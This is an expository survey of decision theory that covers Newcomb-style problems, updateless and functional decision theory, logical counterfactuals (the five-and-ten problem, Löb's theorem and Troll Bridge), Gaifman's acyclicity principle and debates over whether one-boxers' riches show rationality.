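Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses policies and tested it on Newcomb's problem. Their paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, starts from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which acts to perform. These programs normally assume that the environment responds to what they do and not to what they are disposed to do. The paper cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that common learning methods can fail to find the best policy when this assumption is false, because they can only settle on ratifiable policies.

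The new agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to every hypothesis. It keeps a set of hypotheses, judges each policy by its expected reward under the hypothesis least favourable to it, and follows the policy that scores highest. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent carries their value forward as a fixed sum, whereas ordinary updating would discard it, so its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. Updateless choice has the same aim, but this agent achieves it through a special kind of updating.

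In the experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent could take one box with any probability *p* from a list of candidates. A predictor with accuracy *a*, between 0.5 and 1, read the policy and predicted one-boxing with probability *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*). The expected reward is therefore:

10 × [*p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*)] + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*a* + *p*(20*a* − 11)

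The last term is positive when *a* is above 0.55, so the agent should always take one box above that value and always take both below it. At *a* = 0.9, for example, one box is worth $9 and two are worth $2. The agent's choices and rewards, averaged over 1,000 episodes, matched these optimal values. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also did as well as possible in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, some versions of which require random choices.

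The agent didn't have to learn any of this, because the researchers gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. They say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Its beliefs didn't change from one episode to the next, so the method of carrying value forward had no effect. The experiment confirms that the program correctly maximizes a known formula, but not that an agent could discover from its own winnings that a predictor was reading its policy. The agents did learn in another of the paper's experiments, but that was a gambling task without a predictor.

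The result also has little bearing on the dispute between Jeffrey and Lewis. The researchers contrast their agent with one that follows causal decision theory and takes both boxes. But in the simulation the program chooses a policy and the predictor then reads it, so the policy is a cause of the prediction. A causal theorist who could choose her policy before the predictor read it would also take one box. The researchers acknowledge that an evidential agent would do the same, but say its reason would be wrong.

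### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case where following the best policy is fatal. You must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

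MacAskill says that under functional decision theory you should take Left and burn to death. He thinks any plausible theory must respect Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that if you are certain what each act would bring, you should choose the one with the best outcome. Under both Jeffrey's rule and Lewis's rule, you should pay the $100.

Whether you should take Left under UDT depends on what the predictor examined. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), she predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb. A policy of taking Left even then gives you one chance in 10²⁴ of meeting a bomb and dying, while with a policy of taking Right you almost certainly lose $100. Left is therefore the better policy if dying is less bad for you than losing $10²⁶. An agent who would not accept that risk of death to save $100 should take Right by the updateless calculation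 too.

But suppose the predictor examined what you would do on finding Left *empty*. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if you see a bomb. You would take Left in the situation she examined, so you see a bomb only if she made a mistake. That is so unlikely that planning to take Right in that case adds almost nothing to your expected cost. On this reading, UDT gives the same advice as everybody else.

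The objection thus applies to the version in which the predictor considers your response to the bomb. In a reply to MacAskill's post, Abram Demski defends taking Left, arguing that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, which implies other ways things could have gone, and Demski thinks we should judge a policy across all of them. Almost nobody with a policy of taking Left ever sees the bomb.

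That is a good reason to want the policy, and MacAskill doesn't have to deny it. He proposes applying causal decision theory separately to acts and to the kind of person one becomes, so the best disposition can sometimes produce a wrong act. He and Demski disagree about whether the situations you might have been in still matter once you know which one you are in. The same disagreement arises over the transparent boxes and the mugging. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, if you are certain of the outcomes, you should also take the visible thousand and keep your $100. Bomb makes the harm of refusing to update much more vivid, but anyone who accepts the principle should already have rejected the updateless choice in those two cases.

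MacAskill also objects that judging by prior expectations would commit you to avocado sandwiches if you once expected to prefer them, even after you found that you prefer hummus. This objection is easier to answer, because a policy can depend on what you find out. Suppose your prior credence in preferring avocado was 0.6, and a sandwich is worth 1 if you prefer it and 0 otherwise. Always choosing avocado then had a prior expected value of 0.6, while choosing whichever you turned out to prefer had one of 1.

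Schwarz's 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* makes the same objection as the Bomb case, using a less exotic example. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it quiet with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you *are* being blackmailed, and that not being blackmailed isn't one of your options. He calls the advice insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

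His case depends heavily on the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer wrongly approaches one in a hundred of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs at most $1, so an updateless agent pays. She refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is below about one in a million. Schwarz does stipulate that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but the claim that updateless agents never give in to blackmail doesn't hold for every error rate.

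Schwarz suggests another way to get the benefits of refusing. Somebody proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in has a good reason to refuse by Lewis's rule, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. His pride changes what he wants, and the decision rule stays the same. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a related defence of updateless choice. It treats the advice as a matter of "cooperating with your past self", a consideration outside decision theory, and aims to keep the recommendations while making them less strange. Someone facing the bomb may still ask why her past self's plan should matter more to her than her life.

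Dai concedes that Bomb has some force against UDT as a theory for humans. If the predictor simulated you seeing a bomb, then when you see one, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person would reason that her choice matters to her only if she is real, and that if she is, she should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". In effect, it requires an agent to care about her copies as much as about herself. Dai says that he didn't entirely intend this assumption, and that it isn't clear how to drop it without losing what makes the theory attractive.

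In 2023 Dai wrote that updateless decision theory had left decision theory more puzzling than ever, and that most of the problems he had worked on were still wide open. A program that knows its own code can treat the connection between its decisions and a predictor's as a well-defined mathematical question. Humans have no such code to examine, and Dai didn't know how they should reason about these connections. He also considered it an open question how to define what would follow if a procedure returned something other than its actual output, and whether any such definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

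## Reasoning about your choice when you know your own procedure

To rank its policies, an updateless agent has to work out what would happen under each one. This question is stranger for a program that can read its own code and has a full description of its surroundings than for a person who doesn't yet know what she will do. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one act. It is unclear what "would happen" if it selected another, because selecting another would contradict its code.

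A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed procedure returned an output it does not actually return. People seem able to judge some claims about what would happen if a false statement of logic or mathematics were true. Most mathematicians doubt that every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve, but we can say that internet encryption would fail if this were true. Soares and Fallenstein think this claim would still seem right after somebody proved that some of these puzzles can't be solved quickly.

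An agent can't use formal logic to work out what would happen if it took an act it can prove it won't take. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. A program that can prove it won't take an act can therefore prove both that it will be rich if it takes the act and that it will be ruined if it does. Credences don't help either, because C(S|A) is undefined when the agent's credence in A is 0. An agent that knows its own code and is certain of every logical truth has a credence of 0 in every act but one, so C(S|A) for the others is 0/0.

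### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly this can go in a very easy choice. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is money. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

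One would expect the search to fail and the program to take the 10. But if the program searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that a formal system can prove the following about some statement: if the system has a proof of the statement, then the statement is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is:

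□(□P → P) → □P

A system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. This is surprising because one might expect it to be able to prove such a statement for every P.

Let P be the statement "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The program will find a proof of P if it searches for long enough. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the 5.
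3. It will receive $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It won't take the 10, so the second half of P has a false "if" part and is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The program knows its own code, so it can prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. The program finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

This is not a contradiction, because in logic "If it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true whenever the program doesn't take the 10. The mistake is to use that statement to judge what the 10 is worth. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the program never finds out what it would have got by taking the 10.

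They admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the program take the 5 whenever it finds a suitable proof. A more even-handed program would look for any proof of what both acts yield and take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the 10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the surroundings become more complicated. If the payment depended on a long calculation that gave the same results, the program might find a spurious proof first.

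### Taking the act you have ruled out

One repair, called the chicken rule, makes the program immediately take any act it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose again that P is provable. The program can also prove from the payment rule that it gets 10 if it takes the 10. It can't get both 0 and 10, so it has proved that it won't take the 10. Under the chicken rule it then takes the 10 and gets $10, which makes P false. Step 5 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. As long as its logic is consistent, the program never finds a proof that it won't take an act, and it ends up with the $10.

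Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that gets this protection without a separate rule. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it looks for a proof that some act leads to that outcome, and it takes the first act for which it finds one. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some act, it could also prove that the act led to the best outcome, which would be a reason to take it. Against an identical program in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it finds no proof that either act yields 3. It then proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

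This protection covers only the program's reasoning about itself. Suppose the program has to find the best option for another program, which always picks Low from the options High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. It may output Medium, because it can prove that the other program never picks Medium, and can therefore also prove "if the other program picks Medium, it gets 3".

Sam Eisenstat found that the chicken rule also creates a difficulty, called the Troll Bridge problem. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading 0, and being blown up −10. A troll will blow up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. This agent uses credences, so its chicken rule is to cross if it has credence 0 that it will cross, and to wade if it has credence 0 that it will wade. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected value, or wades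 if the two are tied. It is certain of anything it can prove.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this implication about itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to −10, and it therefore wades.

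The agent refuses to cross because it is certain that the explosion would happen if it did, not because it is weighing a risk. It would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. In an earlier version, the troll sets off the explosion if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent. Refusing is easier to defend there, because that agent acts only on proofs and can't prove its own logic consistent. But an agent with credences should be able to accept a small risk for a large gain.

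A chess player would make a similar mistake if she saw a queen sacrifice that forced checkmate in four moves, but rejected it because she thought only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. She would be treating the move as a symptom of being a bad player, as Jeffrey's rule treats smoking as a symptom of the lesion.

### Random choices and uncertainty

Another way to stop an agent from ruling out its options is to make it occasionally choose at random. It then gives each act some credence, and if it faces the same problem often enough, it learns from experience that taking the 10 yields more than taking the 5. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must be unable to predict when it will choose at random. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

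The weakness of this method is that an act can have different results when it is chosen at random than when the agent normally chooses it. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, so the applicant's experiments would suggest that stealing is profitable. But if the applicant normally stole, the interviewer would foresee it and not offer the job.

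The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent normally takes both boxes but takes only one in a random 1% of cases, and the predictor foresees only its normal choice. Whenever it takes one box, it gets nothing. If it normally took one box instead, it would get $1,001,000 whenever it randomly took both. Either way, the agent sees that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so it can't learn from these experiments that agents who normally take one box earn more.

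The Troll Bridge problem remains too, if the troll counts a random crossing as dumb. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

A real machine arguably can't be certain what it will do, since a cosmic ray could always damage its circuits. Every act then has a credence above 0, but the consequences the machine expects from an act may still not be sensible. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making her do the opposite of what she decides, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will decide on the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her. Under Jeffrey's rule the $100 is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so she takes the $1, as she expected.

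She falls into this trap only if she is extremely confident that she won't decide on the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, Jeffrey's rule favours the $100 as long as she gives herself more than about a 1 in 110,000 chance of deciding on it. Few people are that sure they will choose badly, but a program that has worked out its own output may be.

An agent can also be uncertain about logical facts, such as the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. If it doesn't yet know what its own code will return, it can give each output some credence. But this doesn't guarantee that its conditional credences will be reasonable, and the uncertainty may disappear as the agent thinks. The troll argument only requires the agent to find one proof and accept it, not to know every logical truth.

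A more drastic response is to weaken the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three principles about agents that can form statements about their own beliefs: such an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic can prove. Many standard logics of knowledge add that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent then knows, for every statement P, that if it knows P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore knows every statement, including the false ones. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this result. Blocking the theorem would remove the spurious proof, but the agent would still need a way to judge what follows from an output it doesn't return.

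### Functional decision theory

An agent using Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't deduce anything from a false supposition. It treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

The method comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Pearl's "do" operation sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves everything else alone. One version of causal decision theory ranks each act *a* by:

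E[value | do(act = *a*)]

For an agent that has observed *x*, FDT replaces the physical act with the output of the agent's decision function:

E[value | do(output of this function, given *x* = *a*)]

(Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks policies, as updateless decision theory does.)

In the five-and-ten problem, an arrow runs from the function's output to the payment. If the agent sets the output to "take the 10", the payment becomes $10, whatever the agent can prove about what the function actually returns. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function to both the act and the prediction, because the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides. Setting the output therefore also changes the prediction, so each option has the same value as it does under Jeffrey's rule, and the agent takes one box.

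The theories differ over the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion, that surviving is worth $1,000,000, and that people without the lesion slightly dislike smoking. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Her function affects whether she smokes, but not whether she has the lesion or gets cancer. If *p* is her credence that she has the lesion, smoking is better by $1,000*p*. The $1,000 is multiplied by *p* because people with the lesion have different preferences from people without it and therefore run a different function, and the function she is evaluating controls her act only if she has the lesion.

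Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed Jeffrey's rule and refrained from smoking, there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

They prefer a blackmail case, in which self-knowledge doesn't remove the problem. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that her house is safe, so by Jeffrey's rule she should pay. Under FDT, her function affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a function that pays has an expected cost of $10,000 + 0.99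 × $1,000 = $10,990, and one that refuses has an expected cost of $10,000, so she should refuse.

### Why dependence is not correlation

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with calculators. If two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, compute 6,288 + 1,048, both show 7,336. Neither affects the other, but both results depend on the same sum. If both calculators are also pink, their colours match but don't depend on anything in common. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call each display's dependence on the sum "subjunctive dependence", and they treat causal dependence as a special case of it.

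This kind of dependence remains when the agent learns more. Someone who already knows that the answer is 7,336 gets no evidence from either calculator about what the other will show, but both displays still depend on the sum. Likewise, an agent who knows what she will choose may gain no further evidence from her choice, but under FDT the prediction still depends on her function.

They also offer an argument that doesn't rely on calculators. Before the predictor examined her, a follower of causal decision theory would gladly bind herself to take one box, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking in the lesion case, even before any cancer had spread. So she has to accept that the two problems differ in some way, though she can still deny that the difference matters after the prediction.

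It is harder to tell whether two people resemble calculators closely enough for one's choice to be evidence of the other's. Lewis thought that moderate similarity between two prisoners could make each one's choice good evidence of the other's. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, objects that similar things can still behave independently. Two identical coins in separate rooms will land heads about equally often, but one toss is no evidence about the other. Even Lewis's low threshold of 0.5005 requires a correlation of 0.001, which Gaifman thinks would take very strong evidence to establish. His example works if choosing is like tossing a coin, but two prisoners working through the same reasoning are more like calculators doing the same sum.

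Between these extremes, FDT's recommendation is often unclear. Neal's predictor predicts that a person will choose as most of her group would, and has no model of anyone's reasoning. Its predictions seem to correlate with her decision function without depending on it. If so, FDT recommends that she take both boxes, even if the predictor is right 77% of the time.

### What the theory leaves undefined

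Yudkowsky and Soares want an operation that takes any logical statement and describes the world as it would be if that statement were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume the agent already has a graph of what depends on what. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

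Soares and Fallenstein show how much the graph has to contain. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. To calculate this, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's choice depends on both the agent's function and a source of randomness. The agent may have to recognize its own function in somebody else's code, perhaps in another programming language. It also has to decide how a change in its output would affect a program that uses only a rough model of it.

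An agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if it used a different function, because the predictor examined the function the agent actually uses. The agent would have to imagine the predictor responding as if the actual function behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether a conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't know which of the two is the contradiction, whereas a program may have proved what it will return. This difference matters because most of the theory's disputed advice depends on which arrows the graph contains. Once someone has drawn an arrow from the function to the prediction and none to the lesion,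 the advice follows by calculation.

### Whether there is anything left to decide

Lewis held that a deliberating agent can't be certain what she will do. A program with full access to its own code is always at least implicitly certain what it will do, so on a strict reading of his view it never has a decision to make.

A program that knows its own procedure may still have to work out what it will choose, and that may take as long as deciding. Gaifman describes a woman who has settled her preferences and estimates and has only a slow calculation left. A friend who knows all this and calculates faster tells her that she will choose A, so she takes A without finishing. Gaifman finds nothing incoherent in this, because the woman had already chosen whichever option met a certain mathematical condition. A program that finds its own output in this way has found out what it chose, which doesn't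 imply that it made no choice.

Whether the agent can still compare its options depends on the rule it uses. To use Jeffrey's rule, it must have a credence above 0 in each act. Under the chicken rule, a program would defy any proof about its own act, so a consistent program can't rule an act out. This in effect builds Lewis's requirement into the program, but the chicken rule also causes the trouble at the bridge. Under FDT, the agent doesn't need to be uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who is almost sure that she will take one box and that the million is there. She has no reason to switch to both, because when she supposes that her function returns "both", she also supposes that the predictor foresaw it. Even if she were completely certain, she could still compare the two outputs, provided that she has the graph.

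Demski and Garrabrant think these problems look easy because we see them from outside. We can replace one program in the five-and-ten problem with another and see that the new one does better, but the program inside the problem can't do that. They don't expect intelligent machines to constantly make mistakes because they predict their own acts, but they think the examples show that we don't understand how people avoid such mistakes. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might believe that she would take the $5 only if she were blind. This belief is odd but harmless, because the $5 still looks worse. It would be harmful only if she were about to take the $5 and had equally odd beliefs about the $10.

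### Gaifman's ban on self-referring reasons

Gaifman answers by restricting the reasons an agent may use. Under his acyclicity principle, her reasons for choosing A may refer to A, but not to her *choosing* A. He makes an exception for choices meant to communicate something to someone else, such as meeting a friend at the airport as a sign of affection. The principle implies Levi's and Spohn's view that an agent shouldn't use predictions of her own choice while she deliberates.

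In one of Gaifman's puzzles, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. The trustworthy Mr. Z promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but if Adam expects a $100 bonus for it, it is rational and earns no bonus. The same is true of taking both. Gaifman compares this to the sentence "this sentence is false". He thinks Adam should exclude the promise from his deliberation and take both boxes, because $20 is more than $10. The promise still has meaning for others, since Adam could earn the bonus by acting on a whim, but he can't use it as a reason for his choice.

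The principle also applies to expert advice. A friend asks Eve for a loan. Cassandra, who has an excellent record, warns Eve that he probably won't repay it, and predicts that Eve will lend him the money. Eve averages Cassandra's probabilities with her own. In Gaifman's figures, if she gives Cassandra's a weight of 0.8, lending has an expected value of −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra wrong about Eve's choice, which might reduce the weight to 0.7. Lending would then have an expected value of 0.36, so Eve should lend, but that would prove Cassandra right and restore the original weight. Gaifman breaks the loop by excluding Cassandra's prediction about Eve's choice, so Eve refuses.

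The ban also gives a simple answer to the five-and-ten problem. The program takes the 5 because it has proved that it would get 0 by taking the 10, and its only proof relies on the fact that it will choose the 5. If it may not use that fact, its remaining reason is that 10 is more than 5, which favors taking the 10. At the bridge, an agent that crossed because 10 is more than 0 would be safe, because that is not a dumb reason.

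But the ban conflicts with FDT when an agent faces her twin. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent reasons that her twin is reasoning the same way, so if this reasoning leads her to cooperate, her twin will cooperate too. Gaifman rejects this argument as cyclic. He adds that it refutes itself, because once she concludes that her twin will cooperate, she does better by defecting. FDT blocks that last step by supposing that the twin's choice would change with hers. Gaifman would let her cooperate if she had some other kind of evidence that her twin would act as she does.

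He accepts such evidence in Newcomb's problem. If an agent has repeatedly seen one-boxers find the million and two-boxers miss it, he doubts that she can still say her choice has no bearing on what she will find. He would take one box, and he says people can do this even though they can't change a world that punishes intelligence. He rejects Lewis's excuse that the riches were never available to two-boxers.

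His principle therefore settles the five-and-ten problem more easily than Newcomb's. It requires an agent to treat her choice as independent of everything it has no bearing on, but she must first decide what those things are. Gaifman says causality usually determines this, but not in Newcomb's problem, where he admits the question can be "quite tricky".

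## Judging a procedure by how well its users do

Gaifman would take one box because people who do so keep finding the million. Lewis thought this success couldn't settle the dispute, and called the result a standoff. Philosophers have since restated the argument from riches more carefully, and some have built cases in which followers of Jeffrey's rule end up poorer.

### The argument line by line

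Ahmed and Huw Price gave a careful version of the argument in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012). Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out in four lines, which come to this:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So anyone who follows causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem takes the option that foreseeably does worse.

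Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Causal theorists accept the first two lines. Whether they accept the rest depends on what "does better" means. If it means one-boxers are richer on average, all four lines are true, and causal theorists reject only the final step, from "two-boxers are poorer" to "two-boxers choose irrationally". If it means a person facing the boxes would get more by taking one than both, they reject the third line, because the first two don't support it.

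Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that it doesn't help to add the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. An option's expected return in this sense is its V, so this premise is just Jeffrey's rule. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and supposedly the best explanation is that they choose rationally.

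Wells offers a different explanation, which he illustrates with a problem called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always makes a million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always makes a thousand. Blue wastes $1,000 every month by not taking the second box, but is rich because of better opportunities. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue. If the predictor uses a brain scan, they are rich because they tend to have whatever property the scan detects.

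An evidentialist can agree that people should take both boxes in Bluecomb and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. People know the colour of their own eyes, so Jeffrey's rule also recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, and among people who know that their eyes are blue, two-boxers are richer. In Newcomb's problem people don't know what the scan found, and among people with the same information, one-boxers are richer. Both sides already accept Bluecomb's lesson that some comparisons are unfair.

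One possible test of fairness is not neutral between causal theorists and evidentialists. Under this test, comparing people's results is a fair way to judge their choices only if their situations were the same, apart from the choices themselves and whatever those choices made a difference to. Causal theorists think a choice makes a difference only to its effects, while evidentialists also count what it is evidence for. Anyone who uses the test has to settle their dispute first, so the argument ends in deadlock.

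In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues against the two-boxers' excuse that they never had an opportunity to make more than a thousand dollars. In a Frankfurt case, a bystander is ready to make a person act in a certain way but never intervenes, because she acts that way anyway. Philosophers who use these cases typically claim that the bystander deprives her of the opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't also use the two-boxers' excuse, so his argument is a problem only for causal theorists who accept the claim.

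### Looking for a fair long run

A causal theorist who calls a comparison unfair should be able to describe a fair one. Gallow tries out several proposals in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Erica would compare people who have the same options, beliefs and desires and face the same choice repeatedly. She thinks whoever can expect to be richer on average is more rational. Chloe would also require them to have equal opportunities.

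She first proposes that a choice is irrational if the other option would have earned more in the long run that the chooser should expect. A one-boxer should expect mostly full boxes, and would have earned $1,000 more each time by taking both. A two-boxer should expect mostly empty boxes, and would have earned $1,000 less each time by taking one, so Chloe wins. This test applies Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability to long runs and, like that idea, can count every option as irrational. Suppose a predictor who is 80% reliable has put $100 behind whichever of two doors she expected the contestant not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, and would have averaged $80 with the white one. Someone who always opens the white door would likewise have done better with the black one, so both choices are irrational.

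Chloe then judges ways of choosing instead of single choices. She uses the long run of someone who opens each door half the time. The money is behind each door equally often in that long run, so she calculates that every way of choosing averages $50. Erica replies that the predictor is still right 80% of the time about someone who chooses like this, so that person will actually average $20.

Chloe could calculate as if nobody could predict her, but this goes wrong in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and otherwise nothing. If Chloe takes X seven times out of eight, the envelopes look equally good to her, and she expects to average $20. She actually averages $11.25, while Erica gets $20 by taking Y every time. Chloe can hardly blame the difference on worse opportunities, because she knew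 she was predictable and left that out of her calculation.

Her last proposal is to compare how much money people waste. Someone who always takes X averages $10 when she could have had $20, so she wastes $10. Someone who always takes Y gets $20 when X would have averaged $90, so she wastes $70. Chloe should therefore take X. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer wastes $1,000 and a two-boxer wastes nothing. When there are only two options, this proposal leads to the same choice as Gallow's own rule for comparing improvements.

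The proposal gives causal theorists a connection between rationality and money, but it won't persuade Erica, because she doesn't accept that options should be compared by holding the prediction fixed, which is how the proposal measures waste. Under the proposal, Chloe should also take an envelope that will earn her half as much on average as Erica earns. Chloe accepts this, and says that rational people can predictably end up worse off.

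### A coin toss, a predictor and a light

Wells looks for a case in which followers of Jeffrey's rule end up poorer even though everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Taking it for free is worth $1,000 on average and buying it is worth −$2,000, so nobody should buy it.

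Wells then adds a predictor, who forecasts after the coin toss whether the agent will buy the box. If the box holds the check and she expects the agent to take it for free, she turns a light on. If it holds the invoice and she expects the agent to buy it, she turns the light off. In the other two cases, she tosses another fair coin to decide whether the light is on or off. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

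Suppose that the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and the agent buys the box, it must contain the check, because the light is always off for buyers with the invoice. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the chance that it contains the check is only 2/3. The expected values are:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

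Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent should buy the box whatever the light shows. Eva follows that rule and knows she will keep following it. If she looks, she will buy the box and can expect to lose $2,000. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and can expect to lose only $1,000, so she pays. Casey, who follows Lewis's rule, looks at the light and takes the box for free, because this is $3,000 better whatever is inside. She gains $1,000 on average.

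Wells gets the same result with a predictor who is 99% reliable. But with these sums of money, Jeffrey's rule recommends buying only if the predictor is right more than about 96.8% of the time.

Buyers do better than people who take the box for free in each row of the table, but they do worse overall because the light is on for only a quarter of them, compared with three-quarters of the others. A fair coin decided what was in everybody's box, so Wells thinks Eva can't blame her losses on bad opportunities. Eva might say that she loses only because she can't bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this doesn't explain why Casey does better.

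Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his claim is true. He derives four problems from the example and argues that followers of Jeffrey's rule do at least as well in all of them. As Weatherson explains the reply, Eva and Casey have different evidence when they decide whether to pay the fee, because Eva expects to buy the box if she looks and Casey doesn't. Weatherson thinks this complaint would also rule out the original argument, since in Newcomb's problem the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one.

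But in Newcomb's problem, Eva and Casey can agree about how likely the million is given each choice, and Jeffrey's rule uses no other credences, whereas in Wells's case they disagree about what will happen if they look. Even a follower of Lewis's rule would pay the fee if she expected to switch to Jeffrey's rule before seeing the light. The fee is therefore a sensible precaution for Eva, and any mistake must be in the later decision to buy, which she can defend by pointing to the table. Still, she would pay up to $3,000 to avoid following her own rule's later advice.

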